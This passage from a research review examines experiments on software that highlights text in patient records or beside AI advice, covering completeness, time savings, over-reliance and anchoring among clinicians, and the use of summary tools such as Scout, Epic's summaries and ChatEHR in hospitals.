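Dropouts and exclusions weaken the result further. Of the 60 people recruited, 16 did not complete the tasks, and the researchers excluded another 9, mostly for mistakes such as using the wrong search method. That left groups of 7, 13 and 15, which the researchers reweighted to correct the imbalance.

People who type a search term know that an unmarked sentence did not match it. That may make over-reliance less likely than with a tool that chooses what is relevant, but the risk of a narrow view remains. One participant said that with the smarter search, "I wasn't focussing on the case as much but just looking for words." Others preferred to read the notes in full when they needed an overview of the patient. Every question in the experiment had its answer in the notes, so the experiment did not test whether people would notice an important fact that nobody had asked about.

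Software could suggest which notes to open before a clinician searches for them. In *Conceptualizing Machine Learning for Dynamic Information Retrieval of Electronic Health Record Notes*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a model on logs from an emergency department to predict which notes clinicians would read next. They write in the abstract that a user study found their approach can help clinicians retrieve relevant information more efficiently. In that study, two doctors reviewed the records of five patients and judged which notes were relevant, and the researchers compared those judgements with the model's ten top-ranked notes. Neither doctor worked with the model's suggestions, and the researchers did not measure time. The results show that the model often agrees with doctors, which is a reason to test whether its suggestions make clinicians more efficient, but this study did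 not test that.

For a patient with abdominal pain and fever, one doctor at first skipped a note on a surgical check from three days earlier and realised only later that the operation mattered. The model had ranked that note second. For another patient with a long history, the model left out older notes that clinicians had read, such as those about a transplant ten years before. Jiang and colleagues trained the model on what clinicians had opened, which was mostly recent notes. A tool trained this way can save clicks, but it will tend not to highlight the same old notes that hurried clinicians skip.

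### Filling in forms with the evidence marked

Research staff often read records to fill in a form, which is called chart abstraction. Highlighting suits this work well because the questions are fixed and someone can check the answers. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that reads notes about cancer patients on immunotherapy. The system looks for six side effects, such as inflammation of the lungs or bowel, records details such as their severity, and highlights the passages that support its answers.

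Sixteen research coordinators and one research nurse worked on 20 notes, some with the system and some without, in a randomised order. With the system, the median time per note fell from 428 seconds to 242 (43.5%), and the share of notes on which a participant graded all six current side effects correctly rose from 19.4% to 25.9%. This is the best evidence of a time saving from any of the experiments, because the order was random and the researchers timed the work from video recordings.

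The system also filled in the answers, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from the highlighting. Participants said the highlighted passages let them check an answer without rereading the whole note. Highlights like these show where an answer came from, and their usefulness depends on the person checking it.

The agreement figures suggest that people may often have deferred to the system. Agreement on the severity of current side effects, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no more than chance), rose from 0.22 to 0.85 on one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 on the other. Accuracy on the same grades rose only from 76.3% to 80.9%, a rise that could be due to chance. People who agree far more often but are right only slightly more often must be sharing more of their mistakes, as the theory predicts for several readers who depend on one tool.

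Gallifant and colleagues think participants probably anchored on the system's suggestions, and they note that they could not distinguish useful consistency from complacency in the study. Consistent records are useful in themselves for a research registry, but if the system grades a patient's side effect too low, that patient doesn't benefit when several reviewers agree on the error.

Screening patients for clinical trials is a similar task. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a randomised study by Guido and colleagues in which people working with AI screened cancer patients as accurately as people reading charts by hand, and in substantially less time. The study supports using AI to help screen charts, but it is not evidence for highlighting specifically.

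### Time, completeness and unmarked content compared

The experiments measured such different things that averaging their results would be meaningless. The table lists the results side by side, with the unaided figure first.

| What the software marked | Readers | Time | Completeness or accuracy | Unmarked content found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences about bleeding | 13 doctors | Not reported | 45% → 93% and 26% → 75% of mentions | Not reported separately |
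| New information | 8 interns | 21.6 → 18.3 minutes per case (not significant) | 27 → 9 items not retrieved (not significant) | Not measured |
| Medical concepts | 18 students and graduates | Faster where suggestions were correct, slower where labels were wrong | Slightly higher overall | 74% → 58% |
| Matches for a typed term and its synonyms | 35 doctors and students | 20.2 → 17.9 minutes per patient | 83.8% → 88.1% (p = 0.08) | Not measured |
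| Omissions from a summary | 3 clinicians | 11.4 → 11.3 minutes per review | 50.4% → 60.3% (not significant) | About half, similar to unaided reading |
| Evidence for side effects, with answers filled in | 17 research staff | 428 → 242 seconds per note | 19.4% → 25.9% of notes fully correct | Not reported separately |

The most consistent evidence is that highlighting helps readers search more completely. Results from every experiment suggest that readers found more or answered more accurately, and the gain in the Danish study is too large to be easily explained by a second look. The evidence on time is more mixed. The clearest savings came from typed searches and from software that also filled in the answers. The Danish tool, the purest example of search highlighting, has no published timings.

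Only two results on unmarked content are usable, and they disagree, possibly because readers had more reason to trust the marks in one experiment than in the other. In the annotation experiment, most participants saw suggestions that were always in the right place and covered three-quarters of the concepts, so they may have seen little point in looking for more. Fewer than one in five of the summary tool's flags matched the answer key, and its readers had helped write the paper about it. They had good reason to keep reading, and since they saved no time, it seems they did. In Moher and colleagues' experiment with letters and circles, people also missed more unmarked targets when the circles were reliable. Two small experiments with different tasks cannot confirm this explanation, but it is a reason not to assume that a better model would eliminate over-reliance.

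There is also little evidence that finding more led to better work. In Farri and colleagues' study, one of the researchers compared the interns' notes and found them much alike with and without the tool. In Bedi and colleagues' study, clinicians editing summaries corrected about as many omissions without flags as with them. None of the experiments followed a decision through to a patient's treatment.

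## Experiments with highlights shown beside a model's advice

In most of the search experiments, the software highlighted text and the reader decided what it meant. Other tools also give an answer, such as a diagnosis or a risk score, and present the highlighted text as its reason or source. Even a reader who overlooks nothing can then accept a bad answer because the text beside it looks convincing. The annotators who kept a pre-filled label on the word "sister" made a mild version of this mistake.

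The most detailed evidence comes from physicians answering exam questions with an AI assistant. Other experiments studied online workers reading reviews or clinicians reading X-rays.

### Separating influence from agreement

A doctor who agrees with a tool's correct diagnosis of pneumonia might have made the same diagnosis without it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore record one answer before the advice appears and another afterwards. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. The researchers set aside the four in which the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong, because it is impossible to tell in those cases whether the person relied on the advice or their own judgment.

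The other four provide the counts for the two reliance rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to correct advice after a wrong first answer, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong.

Explanations that raise relative AI reliance can also lower relative self-reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples had relative AI reliance 0.3% to 32.9% higher than with explanations based only on features of the case. But their relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than that of people who saw no explanation.

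High self-reliance is a fair goal only if people can tell when the tool is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if a tool's errors followed no pattern, a person less accurate than the tool would do best to accept all its answers. The two rates also exclude cases in which the person and the tool are both wrong, although a tool that confirms a doctor's mistake may discourage a second look. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports that little research so far has examined whether such measures are valid across fields.

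### Cited passages beside an answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* studied 46 physicians who worked in dermatology in 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. After giving a first answer, the physician saw the answer from CORA, an assistant built on a large language model, along with the passages it cited from clinical guidelines and a textbook. The physician rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and then kept or changed their own.

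The language model that answered the questions also highlighted the relevant sentences in every cited passage. It chose them without access to the answer it had picked, and it could mark text relevant to any of the options. The highlights therefore showed where a passage discussed the question, whether or not the text supported CORA's answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one did worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Relative AI reliance (64.3%) and relative self-reliance (64.6%) were nearly equal overall, but not when the decisions were split by what the physician thought of the citations.

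| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to CORA's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong | Kept their own answer when it was right and CORA's was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, compared with 2 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the wrong answer.

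It was reasonable to trust CORA's answers when a citation seemed to support them. In the 144 such cases where only one side was right, CORA was right 121 times. But its wrong answers in the other 23 cases looked just as well supported. For example, a guideline passage might describe a drug as a treatment for rosacea without showing that it is the best choice for the patient in the question.

In the published counts, CORA's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have done better by accepting all its advice. They would have reached 94.0%, or 84 more correct decisions than they made, if they had ended with the right answer whenever either their initial answer or CORA's was correct. They lost 61 of those 84 by rejecting correct advice, 17 by accepting wrong advice, and six by abandoning a correct answer that matched CORA's.

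Too little reliance therefore led to more wrong answers than too much. The 17 still deserve separate attention because these physicians had the right answer before they saw the tool's, so its advice left them worse off. Physicians who reject good advice are no worse off than they would be without the tool.

The experiment cannot show how much the highlighting contributed to these results, because every case had highlights and the researchers never varied them. The physicians also rated the support themselves after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer may have judged the passages more generously, although they were instructed to rate support separately from correctness. The 34.8% figure is based on only 23 decisions and has a 95% confidence interval of 17.2% to 52.6%.

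The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so reconsidering alone could account for some of the improvement. It probably accounts for little, because in the 44 decisions where both the physician's first answer and CORA's were wrong, no physician ended up with the right answer.

The cited texts were reference works, not patient records. Checking a claim against a record can be easier, since apixaban is either marked as on hold in a note or it isn't. The researchers argue that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers, but a patient record can support a wrong answer when the record itself is wrong. For example, the line about heparin that staff copied forward for four days would have fully supported a summary that listed the patient as due to receive the drug, although nobody had ordered it.

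### Highlighted words beside a prediction

Larger studies have tested explanation highlights on text, but with online workers. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without help, the workers were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the model was right 87% of the time. The heat-map shaded the ten words in each review that had the most weight in the model.

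The heat-map alone raised accuracy only slightly. Showing the model's prediction alone raised it to 61.9%, and showing both raised it to 72.5%. This was nearly as high as the 74.6% reached when the prediction came with a statement that the model was about 87% accurate.

This looks like a success for highlighting, but anyone who obeys an 87% accurate model more often will be right more often, whether or not they understand the highlights. Workers who saw the prediction and heat-map followed the model 78.7% of the time. If a is the share of correct predictions they followed and b the share of wrong ones, then:

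- predictions followed: 0.87a + 0.13b = 0.787
- correct decisions: 0.87a + 0.13(1 − b) = 0.725

Solving these gives a = 0.79 and b = 0.74. The workers followed 79% of the correct predictions and 74% of the wrong ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Lai and Tan found no statistically significant difference between this group's trust in correct and wrong predictions.

Another group saw the prediction with ten words shaded at random. They followed the model 73.4% of the time, significantly more often than workers who saw the prediction alone. Much of the heat-map's persuasive effect therefore came from the presence of shading, regardless of which words were shaded. A reanalysis in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) found that the accuracy statement was better than the heat-map at helping people tell good advice from bad, so stating how often a model is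 right may be more useful than highlighting its input.

Lai and Tan's model was far more accurate than its users, so they had little to add. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose examples on which people and the model were about equally accurate. About 100 workers in each condition judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. All the assisted groups saw the model's prediction and confidence, and some also saw highlights computed with LIME, which removes words and measures how the prediction changes.

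On beer reviews, unaided workers were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. When shown the model's prediction and confidence, workers reached 89%, better than either alone. With highlights for the predicted answer added, they reached 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. The highlights did not significantly change overall accuracy on book reviews either.

The overall figure barely moved because the effects depended on whether the model was right. Highlights made workers more accurate when the model was right and less accurate on beer reviews when it was wrong. Written explanations had the same harmful effect on law school admission questions. But on book reviews, workers who saw highlights did 5% better when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the model's mistakes on book reviews, so workers learned to distrust it. The researchers also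 told workers after every review whether their answer was right, and hospital doctors rarely get such prompt feedback.

According to the abstract, explanations made people more likely to accept the model's recommendation "regardless of its correctness". One would expect this to cause harm, but the book reviews are an exception, which suggests that the effect depends on how obvious the model's errors are.

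Bansal and colleagues had a team member pick short, convincing phrases by hand to highlight for some groups of workers. More workers called these explanations useful (53% compared with 38% on beer reviews), but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The team also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers, in two colours, when the model was unsure. Workers then agreed with the model less often in those cases, as intended, but they still had to work out the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy again did not rise significantly.

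Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier studies of explanations that point to the important features of a case. Two found that these explanations made reliance on advice less appropriate, two found the opposite, and one found no effect. The more recent *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations outside medicine. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

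### Explanations on X-rays

The largest experiments with clinicians used chest X-rays. An X-ray is a poor substitute for a patient's record because a doctor can see the whole image at once, including the parts that aren't highlighted. But these experiments still test whether medical training helps people notice when an explanation is suspicious.

In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 X-rays. Software suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heat-map as well, 20 with a written explanation as well, and 20 with both.

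Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with a written explanation alone than with a heat-map alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They still ranked written explanations highest and heat-maps lowest. They also thought the model with heat-maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the same model made the suggestions in both versions.

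Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was. An explanation can accurately describe features of an image and still accompany the wrong diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong but the written explanation was relatively accurate, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the software than when they saw no explanation. CORA's physicians faced a similar problem when a cited passage was sound but the answer was wrong.

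Explanations helped when correct suggestions came with good explanations and wrong suggestions with poor ones. In those cases, a heat-map and written explanation together raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation. A hospital cannot restrict a tool to such cases, because it doesn't know beforehand which suggestions are wrong.

Participants also took longer when they were shown an explanation. They spent 36.0 seconds on an image with no explanation, 39.6 with a heat-map, 42.8 with a written explanation and 43.1 with both. An explanation beside an answer gives the clinician something extra to check, whereas search highlights can save time by reducing how much the clinician has to read.

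In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat-maps could help clinicians spot a deliberately biased model. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read short case descriptions with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing each patient's breathing failure. Without the model's advice, they were right 73.0% of the time.

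| Model shown | Change in accuracy without heat-maps | Change in accuracy with heat-maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its heat-map coloured features related to age, such as bone density, instead of the lungs. Although the heat-map made the bias visible, some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

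When clinicians used the biased models, heat-maps improved their accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not reduce the harm, but the interval is too wide to rule out a useful benefit. Even a gain of 7.2 points, however, would have made up less than two-thirds of the accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased models.

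A flaw in a text model could be harder to spot, because an outdated "third admission this year" looks more relevant to predicting readmission than bones do to diagnosing pneumonia.

### When a mark makes an error easy to see

Explanations can reduce over-reliance if checking them takes little effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that earlier experiments often used explanations that were about as hard to check as the task was to do, so people had little reason to check them and accepted the AI's answer.

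To vary the effort, they used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named one exit and was wrong one time in five. Some participants also saw its route highlighted, and whenever the exit was wrong, the route passed through a wall. In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlights made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people with highlights accepted fewer wrong exits.

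Giving the route as written directions ("left, up, right") led to more over-reliance than highlighting it, and showed no benefit over giving the answer alone. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. People also checked more carefully when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

Searching a patient's record, like solving the largest maze, takes a long time, while reading one highlighted sentence is quick. Doctors also have more at stake than the 50 cents in the maze experiments. Both facts suggest that highlights could reduce over-reliance in chart review. But every wrong route in the mazes was visibly wrong, and highlighted text often doesn't show that the model's advice is wrong. For instance, a doctor who reads only the highlighted sentence "Hold apixaban today" won't see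 that a later note restarted the drug.

Sources sometimes work better than explanations, perhaps because they are easier to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment with language models in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while source citations were associated with less over-reliance. The CORA results don't necessarily contradict this, because CORA always showed citations, and its physicians resisted wrong answers very well when they judged that the citations didn't support them. A source can protect readers who notice that it doesn't support the answer, but they may be misled if they find a merely relevant passage convincing.

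*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a similar contrast in people's own reports. Those who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report relying less on the AI, and those who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more. These are correlations, so sceptical people may simply be more likely to look at the evidence.

A developer could apply the maze result by marking text that counts against an answer as well as text that supports it. For "Apixaban on hold", the system would search the record for any later mention of the drug and show it beside the original order. Bansal and colleagues tried something similar with two-colour highlights, which did not significantly improve accuracy. However, their second colour marked words that favoured another answer, rather than a fact that settled the question.

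### Anchoring on the advice and anchoring on the text

A tool that gives an answer and highlights text can anchor a doctor on either one. If it rates a patient's risk of bleeding as low, a doctor who would have called the risk high may settle on moderate. Highlights could anchor the doctor even without a rating. For example, if the tool highlights a nosebleed from last winter, the doctor may give too little weight to the patient's black stools, even after reading about them.

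*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) provides direct evidence for the first kind. People assessing pathology images moved their estimates towards those of an AI system, and they appeared to rely on the system's estimates more under time pressure. This is a concern for busy wards, although the study again used images.

Bansal and colleagues warn that their design may have caused anchoring, because workers saw the prediction and the highlights before they had formed a view. When asked how they had used the AI, workers judging reviews more often described it as a starting point than as a check on their own answer. The reverse was true for the law school questions, where the advice appeared in a separate panel. The layout or the harder task may explain this difference.

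The usual remedy is to ask for the person's own answer first. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses data from Bansal and colleagues and from Lai and Tan, reports that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy. Either approach takes more time, since the doctor has to work through the case without the tool's answer.

Experiments also need a first answer to measure relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, so CORA's physicians committed to one before they saw its advice. Doctors using a hospital tool that shows its answer as soon as the record opens don't have the protection of committing first. They might give in to wrong advice more often than CORA's physicians did, and nobody could count how often without first answers to compare.

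Delaying the advice does not stop the doctor from anchoring on the highlighted text if the highlights are already on the screen. The doctor's first answer, which is meant to be independent, would then be based on whatever the tool had marked. To prevent this, the doctor would have to read at least part of the record without highlights, losing some of the time the highlights are supposed to save.

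A search found no experiments that isolate this second kind of anchoring in patient notes. The nearest evidence, a pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, is inconclusive. Highlights for both answers seemed to cause less over-reliance than highlights for the predicted answer alone. The team suggested that with only one colour, a reader could easily stop at a highlighted first sentence and overlook a negative ending. That explanation involves stopping early rather than giving too much weight to one passage after reading them all, and the team did not record what people read.

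Lai and Tan separated highlights from advice by showing some workers a heat-map without the prediction. But they scored only whether each worker judged the review correctly, and they did not compare different highlights on the same review in that condition. To test for anchoring on the text, researchers could give two groups of doctors the same complete note, with the nosebleed highlighted for one group and the black stools for the other. If the groups explained the falling blood count differently, that would suggest anchoring.

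## What clinicians say and what hospital use shows

Researchers have also asked clinicians which kinds of highlighting they like, and some hospitals now use software that links an AI-written summary to its source notes. Users mostly rate these tools well. Far fewer studies have timed the work, and almost none have examined how often users open the source notes or what they overlook.

### Four explanations of a prediction

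Hou and Wang surveyed 32 US clinicians recruited through a freelancing website. Twenty-five were nurses and three were doctors. A model had predicted from intensive-care admission notes whether patients would die in hospital. Each clinician saw four examples, each with a different explanation: LIME highlights, attention highlights, three similar past patients, and a written rationale with reasons for and against the prediction.

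Fifteen clinicians preferred the written rationales and 12 preferred LIME, while none ranked attention first. Twenty-one complained that the attention highlights had little to do with the outcome. LIME's highlights matched the thinking of 14 clinicians, one of whom approved of the highlighted words "intubated" and "unresponsive".

Before the survey, the researchers screened out examples with obviously incorrect or irrelevant information. Clinicians still complained about the attention highlights, so unscreened ones on a ward would probably annoy them more. The screening may also have made the other methods look better than they are, and it meant the survey did not test how clinicians react to a plainly bad explanation.

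The explanations participants liked most also had the weakest connection to the model that made the predictions. GPT-4 wrote these rationales from the note and the prediction, without access to the other model's workings, so it could only offer reasons that would make sense. Fifteen participants praised the rationales as accurate, but in the survey's coding of comments, "accurate" meant that an explanation matched what clinicians expected, so this praise is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness to the model.

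A reasonable explanation also didn't mean that the prediction deserved trust. The model was right for about 88% of test patients. Almost 90% of those patients survived, so predicting survival for everyone would have been right slightly more often, although it would have missed every death.

The survey asked participants to rate how much time their favourite method would save, but did not time them. Ten of the 15 who chose rationales expected considerable or significant savings, as did nine of the 12 who chose LIME. These ratings exclude anyone who disliked the method being rated, and the survey compared the explanations only with one another, not with a plain note. One participant said, "Highlight saves time and we need that", but would have preferred the deeper reasoning of a rationale if there were more time to read. The doctors who tried the Danish bleeding tool also expected to read faster,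 but no timings were published.

### Summaries with clickable sentences

A source highlight has a narrower purpose, which is to help a reader check one claim. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) tested an AI-written summary in which clicking any sentence opens the original note beside the summary, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it.

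Forty-six doctors and medical students tried the tool in half-hour video sessions. They rated it highly, with an average score of 86.25 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire. Participants liked being able to check the statements that mattered without losing their place, and they contrasted this with citations to a long note that the reader must then search.

The score comes from a very controlled setting. The team used two invented charts, one about an ankle injury and one covering several years of outpatient care, and had refined the summaries with clinicians' feedback before the sessions. These ran from November 2023 to January 2024, more than two years before publication. All three authors hold shares in the tool's developer, Abstractive Health, which two of them co-founded. They disclose this and state that they did not measure how long checking took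 or whether participants detected unsupported claims. The study therefore supports the view that clinicians find one-click checking easy, but not that it helps them catch more errors.

The way the software finds its sources is a further reason to test this. It splits the original note into sentences and uses a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Sentences with similar content tend to get similar lists. The software then compares the summary sentence's list, a, with each note sentence's list, b, using cosine similarity:

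similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the lists position by position and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top line is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96. Two identical lists score 1. The software highlights the highest-scoring sentence in the note and labels the match "verified" if it scores at least 0.70 and unverified if it scores lower. The summary sentence stays clickable even when the match is unverified. The team chose 0.70 by reviewing matches internally, not through formal validation.

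Two sentences can be about much the same thing, and so have a high similarity, without one supporting the other. "Apixaban on hold" and "Apixaban no longer on hold" are about the same drug and share most of their words, so they could score above 0.70 although they contradict each other. The formula also gives the same result whichever sentence comes first, but often only one of the two supports the other. For example, "Hold apixaban today, repeat blood count at noon" supports "Apixaban on hold", but the latter is no evidence that anyone planned a blood count.

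A summary sentence can combine facts from several sentences in a note, so showing only one source sentence makes partly supported claims harder to spot. Parambath and colleagues chose a single source to keep the screen simple, and participants described it as sufficient. Their approval is hard to interpret without a test that includes claims that one sentence cannot fully support.

### MedKnowts in an emergency department

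*MedKnowts* (Murray, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the few highlighting tools with published figures on how often users opened the sources. The tool is a note editor that recognises medical terms as the user types and colours them by type, such as symptoms or medications. It also shows a card about the latest term, which may include test results and snippets from the patient's earlier notes. Clicking a snippet opens the full note with that passage highlighted.

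One physician and four scribes, who write notes on doctors' behalf, used the tool for a month with 234 patients in a teaching hospital's emergency department. The scribes said the colours helped them scan their notes, and they gave the tool an average usability score of 83.75. The software made some odd marks. For example, it mistook the word "as" for an abbreviation of a heart condition.

MedKnowts displayed 3,614 cards as users typed, but they opened a full note from a snippet only 24 times, or about once for every ten patients. The most experienced scribe made 21 of those clicks and the physician made the other three. The physicians in Emén and colleagues' experiment opened an average of 2.9 links per patient, but their only task was to review complex records.

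The click figures suggest that busy users may not open a source just because it is offered. They were not necessarily careless, since some cards contained only test results and a snippet may have told the reader enough. One scribe ignored the snippets because writing down what the physician was saying took full attention. The study cannot show whether MedKnowts saved time or reduced missed content, because the physician was a co-author of the paper and legal restrictions on modifying the hospital's commercial software ruled out a comparison with the usual system.

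### Record summaries in daily use

Newer tools use language models to summarise a record. Epic, a major US supplier of record software, offers one that shows a summary of earlier notes when a clinician opens a chart before a visit. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* (Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues, 2025) followed 22 volunteers at NYU Langone Health in New York. For the 17 with complete data, average review time per visit fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds to 3 minutes 4 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. Six of the 17 became slower.

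The six clinicians who had been spending the most time on review saved 49 seconds per visit. Their times might have fallen anyway, because unusually high measurements are often followed by more typical ones, and the study had no comparison group to rule this out.

Users left feedback on 444 of the summaries. They marked 19% as too short or missing important information and 3% as containing false information. One summary wrongly listed a patient as not taking blood thinners. Nobody reported a reference that failed to match the summary, but the study did not count how often users opened the references, so this could mean either that the references were good or that few people checked them. Five of the 22 clinicians said they sometimes skipped the full notes because of the summary.

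A reference cannot show what is in a note the software never processed. According to *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, an early version of Epic's tool at UC San Diego Health could handle only 8,192 tokens, including its own output. Even if every token were a whole word, that would be less than a seventh of the 58,662 words in the median Wisconsin chart.

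The strongest evidence of a time saving comes from Scout, a tool built at Duke University's health system that answers questions about a patient's record and cites a source for each claim. Opening a citation shows an "evidence card" with the relevant passage from the note. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues had 20 doctors, nurses and other staff each complete ten realistic tasks, five with Scout and five with the ordinary record system, in random order. The typical time per task fell from 9.67 minutes to 6.03, including the wait for Scout's answers.

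Senior physicians graded the work without knowing which method had produced it. Accuracy and relevance were no worse with Scout, and completeness was 0.84 points higher on a ten-point scale. But Scout also searched the record and wrote the answers, and no group used it without the citations. The trial therefore cannot show how much the highlighted passages contributed. Gallifant and colleagues' experiment on filling in forms has the same problem.

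The researchers also checked 187 of Scout's claims by hand and found that six lacked proper support. Some relied on information that a later note contradicted, and a link to the old note would not show the contradiction.

*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 people in the health system used Scout for 80,465 tasks over 11 months, most often to summarise part of a record. About 46% of the users whom the team could follow for long enough were active in the sixth month after their first. The published logs cover prompts, response times and costs, but not how often users opened an evidence card.

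Before one discharge-summary task went into clinical use, testers noticed that Scout sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians record doses could spot the mistake. Each dose could have had a correct citation while the total was wrong. The developers instructed Scout to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses, which is safer than relying on readers to redo the sum.

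Stanford's ChatEHR also lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record. Stanford University (2025) reported in June that citations were still in development, and *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) mentions users who expected them. The early results are therefore weak evidence about source highlights, but they show why readers need a way to check the summaries. An automated review of 719 summaries from the first three months found an average of 0.73 statements per summary with no basis in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it.

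Those rates may be too high. Gao and colleagues used a similar automated review on Scout, and when people rechecked 17 claims it had flagged, 11 were supported. ChatEHR has kept growing in any case and had more than 3,400 active users by July 2026, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*.

Shah and colleagues value the time saved by ChatEHR's chat interface at about $2.2 million a year. They assume that each query saves ten minutes of searching, but nobody measured this. The randomised trial of Scout found that Scout saved less than four minutes per task.

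### When ratings and measurements disagree

Eight physicians in one experiment viewed AI-written summaries more favorably than the results supported. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, asked them to answer 19 questions about each of eight heart-failure patients, using a summary with references for some patients and only the ordinary record for the others. The physicians were an average of 51 seconds faster per patient with the summaries, a difference that could be due to chance, and their accuracy was 86.7% with them and 88.1% without. Yet seven of the eight said the summaries would save them time, and all eight said they were likely to use them.

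The abstract reports 88.0% accuracy with summaries and 86.4% without, but these figures compare questions that physicians chose to answer from the summary with questions they chose to answer from the record. Physicians may have used the summary for the easier questions, so the comparison by whether they had access to a summary is more reliable. Neither comparison showed a significant difference.

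| Tool | What users said about time | Time measured | Sources opened | Missed content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedKnowts | Scribes said it saved time | No | 24 times for 234 patients | Not measured |
| Epic's summaries at NYU | 55% said they saved time | 3:22 → 3:04 per visit (not significant) | Not reported | Users marked 19% of rated summaries as too short or missing something important |
| Scout | Survey respondents described saving 5–15 minutes per patient | 9.67 → 6.03 minutes per task | Not reported | Completeness 0.84 points higher out of 10 |
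| ChatEHR's chat interface | Not reported | No, 10 minutes per query assumed | Not reported | Not reported |
| Heart-failure summaries | 7 of 8 expected to save time | 10.30 → 9.45 minutes per patient (not significant) | Physicians used the summary alone for 69.5% of questions | 88.1% → 86.7% of answers correct (not significant) |

The mismatch may arise partly because people judge effort instead of minutes. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a pilot in which physicians received AI-written drafts and reported less burnout. They felt that each draft saved them more than ten minutes, but record logs showed about three at best, according to Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries*. Less tiring work is a real benefit, but a hospital would undo it by booking extra patients to fill the ten minutes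 physicians thought they had saved.

Users also cannot report what they never noticed. Levy and colleagues' annotators believed that pre-filled marks helped them find the remaining concepts, but they found fewer. Silberlust and colleagues' 19% therefore likely misses some omissions, since a clinician who skips the full notes is unlikely to discover one. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, clinicians assessed a similar tool, and 45% of its summaries lacked thoroughness.

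Clinicians may also prefer the explanations most likely to mislead them. This happened with written explanations of X-rays in Kayser and colleagues' study. Hou and Wang's participants also favoured written reasons, which can sound sensible even when the prediction is wrong.

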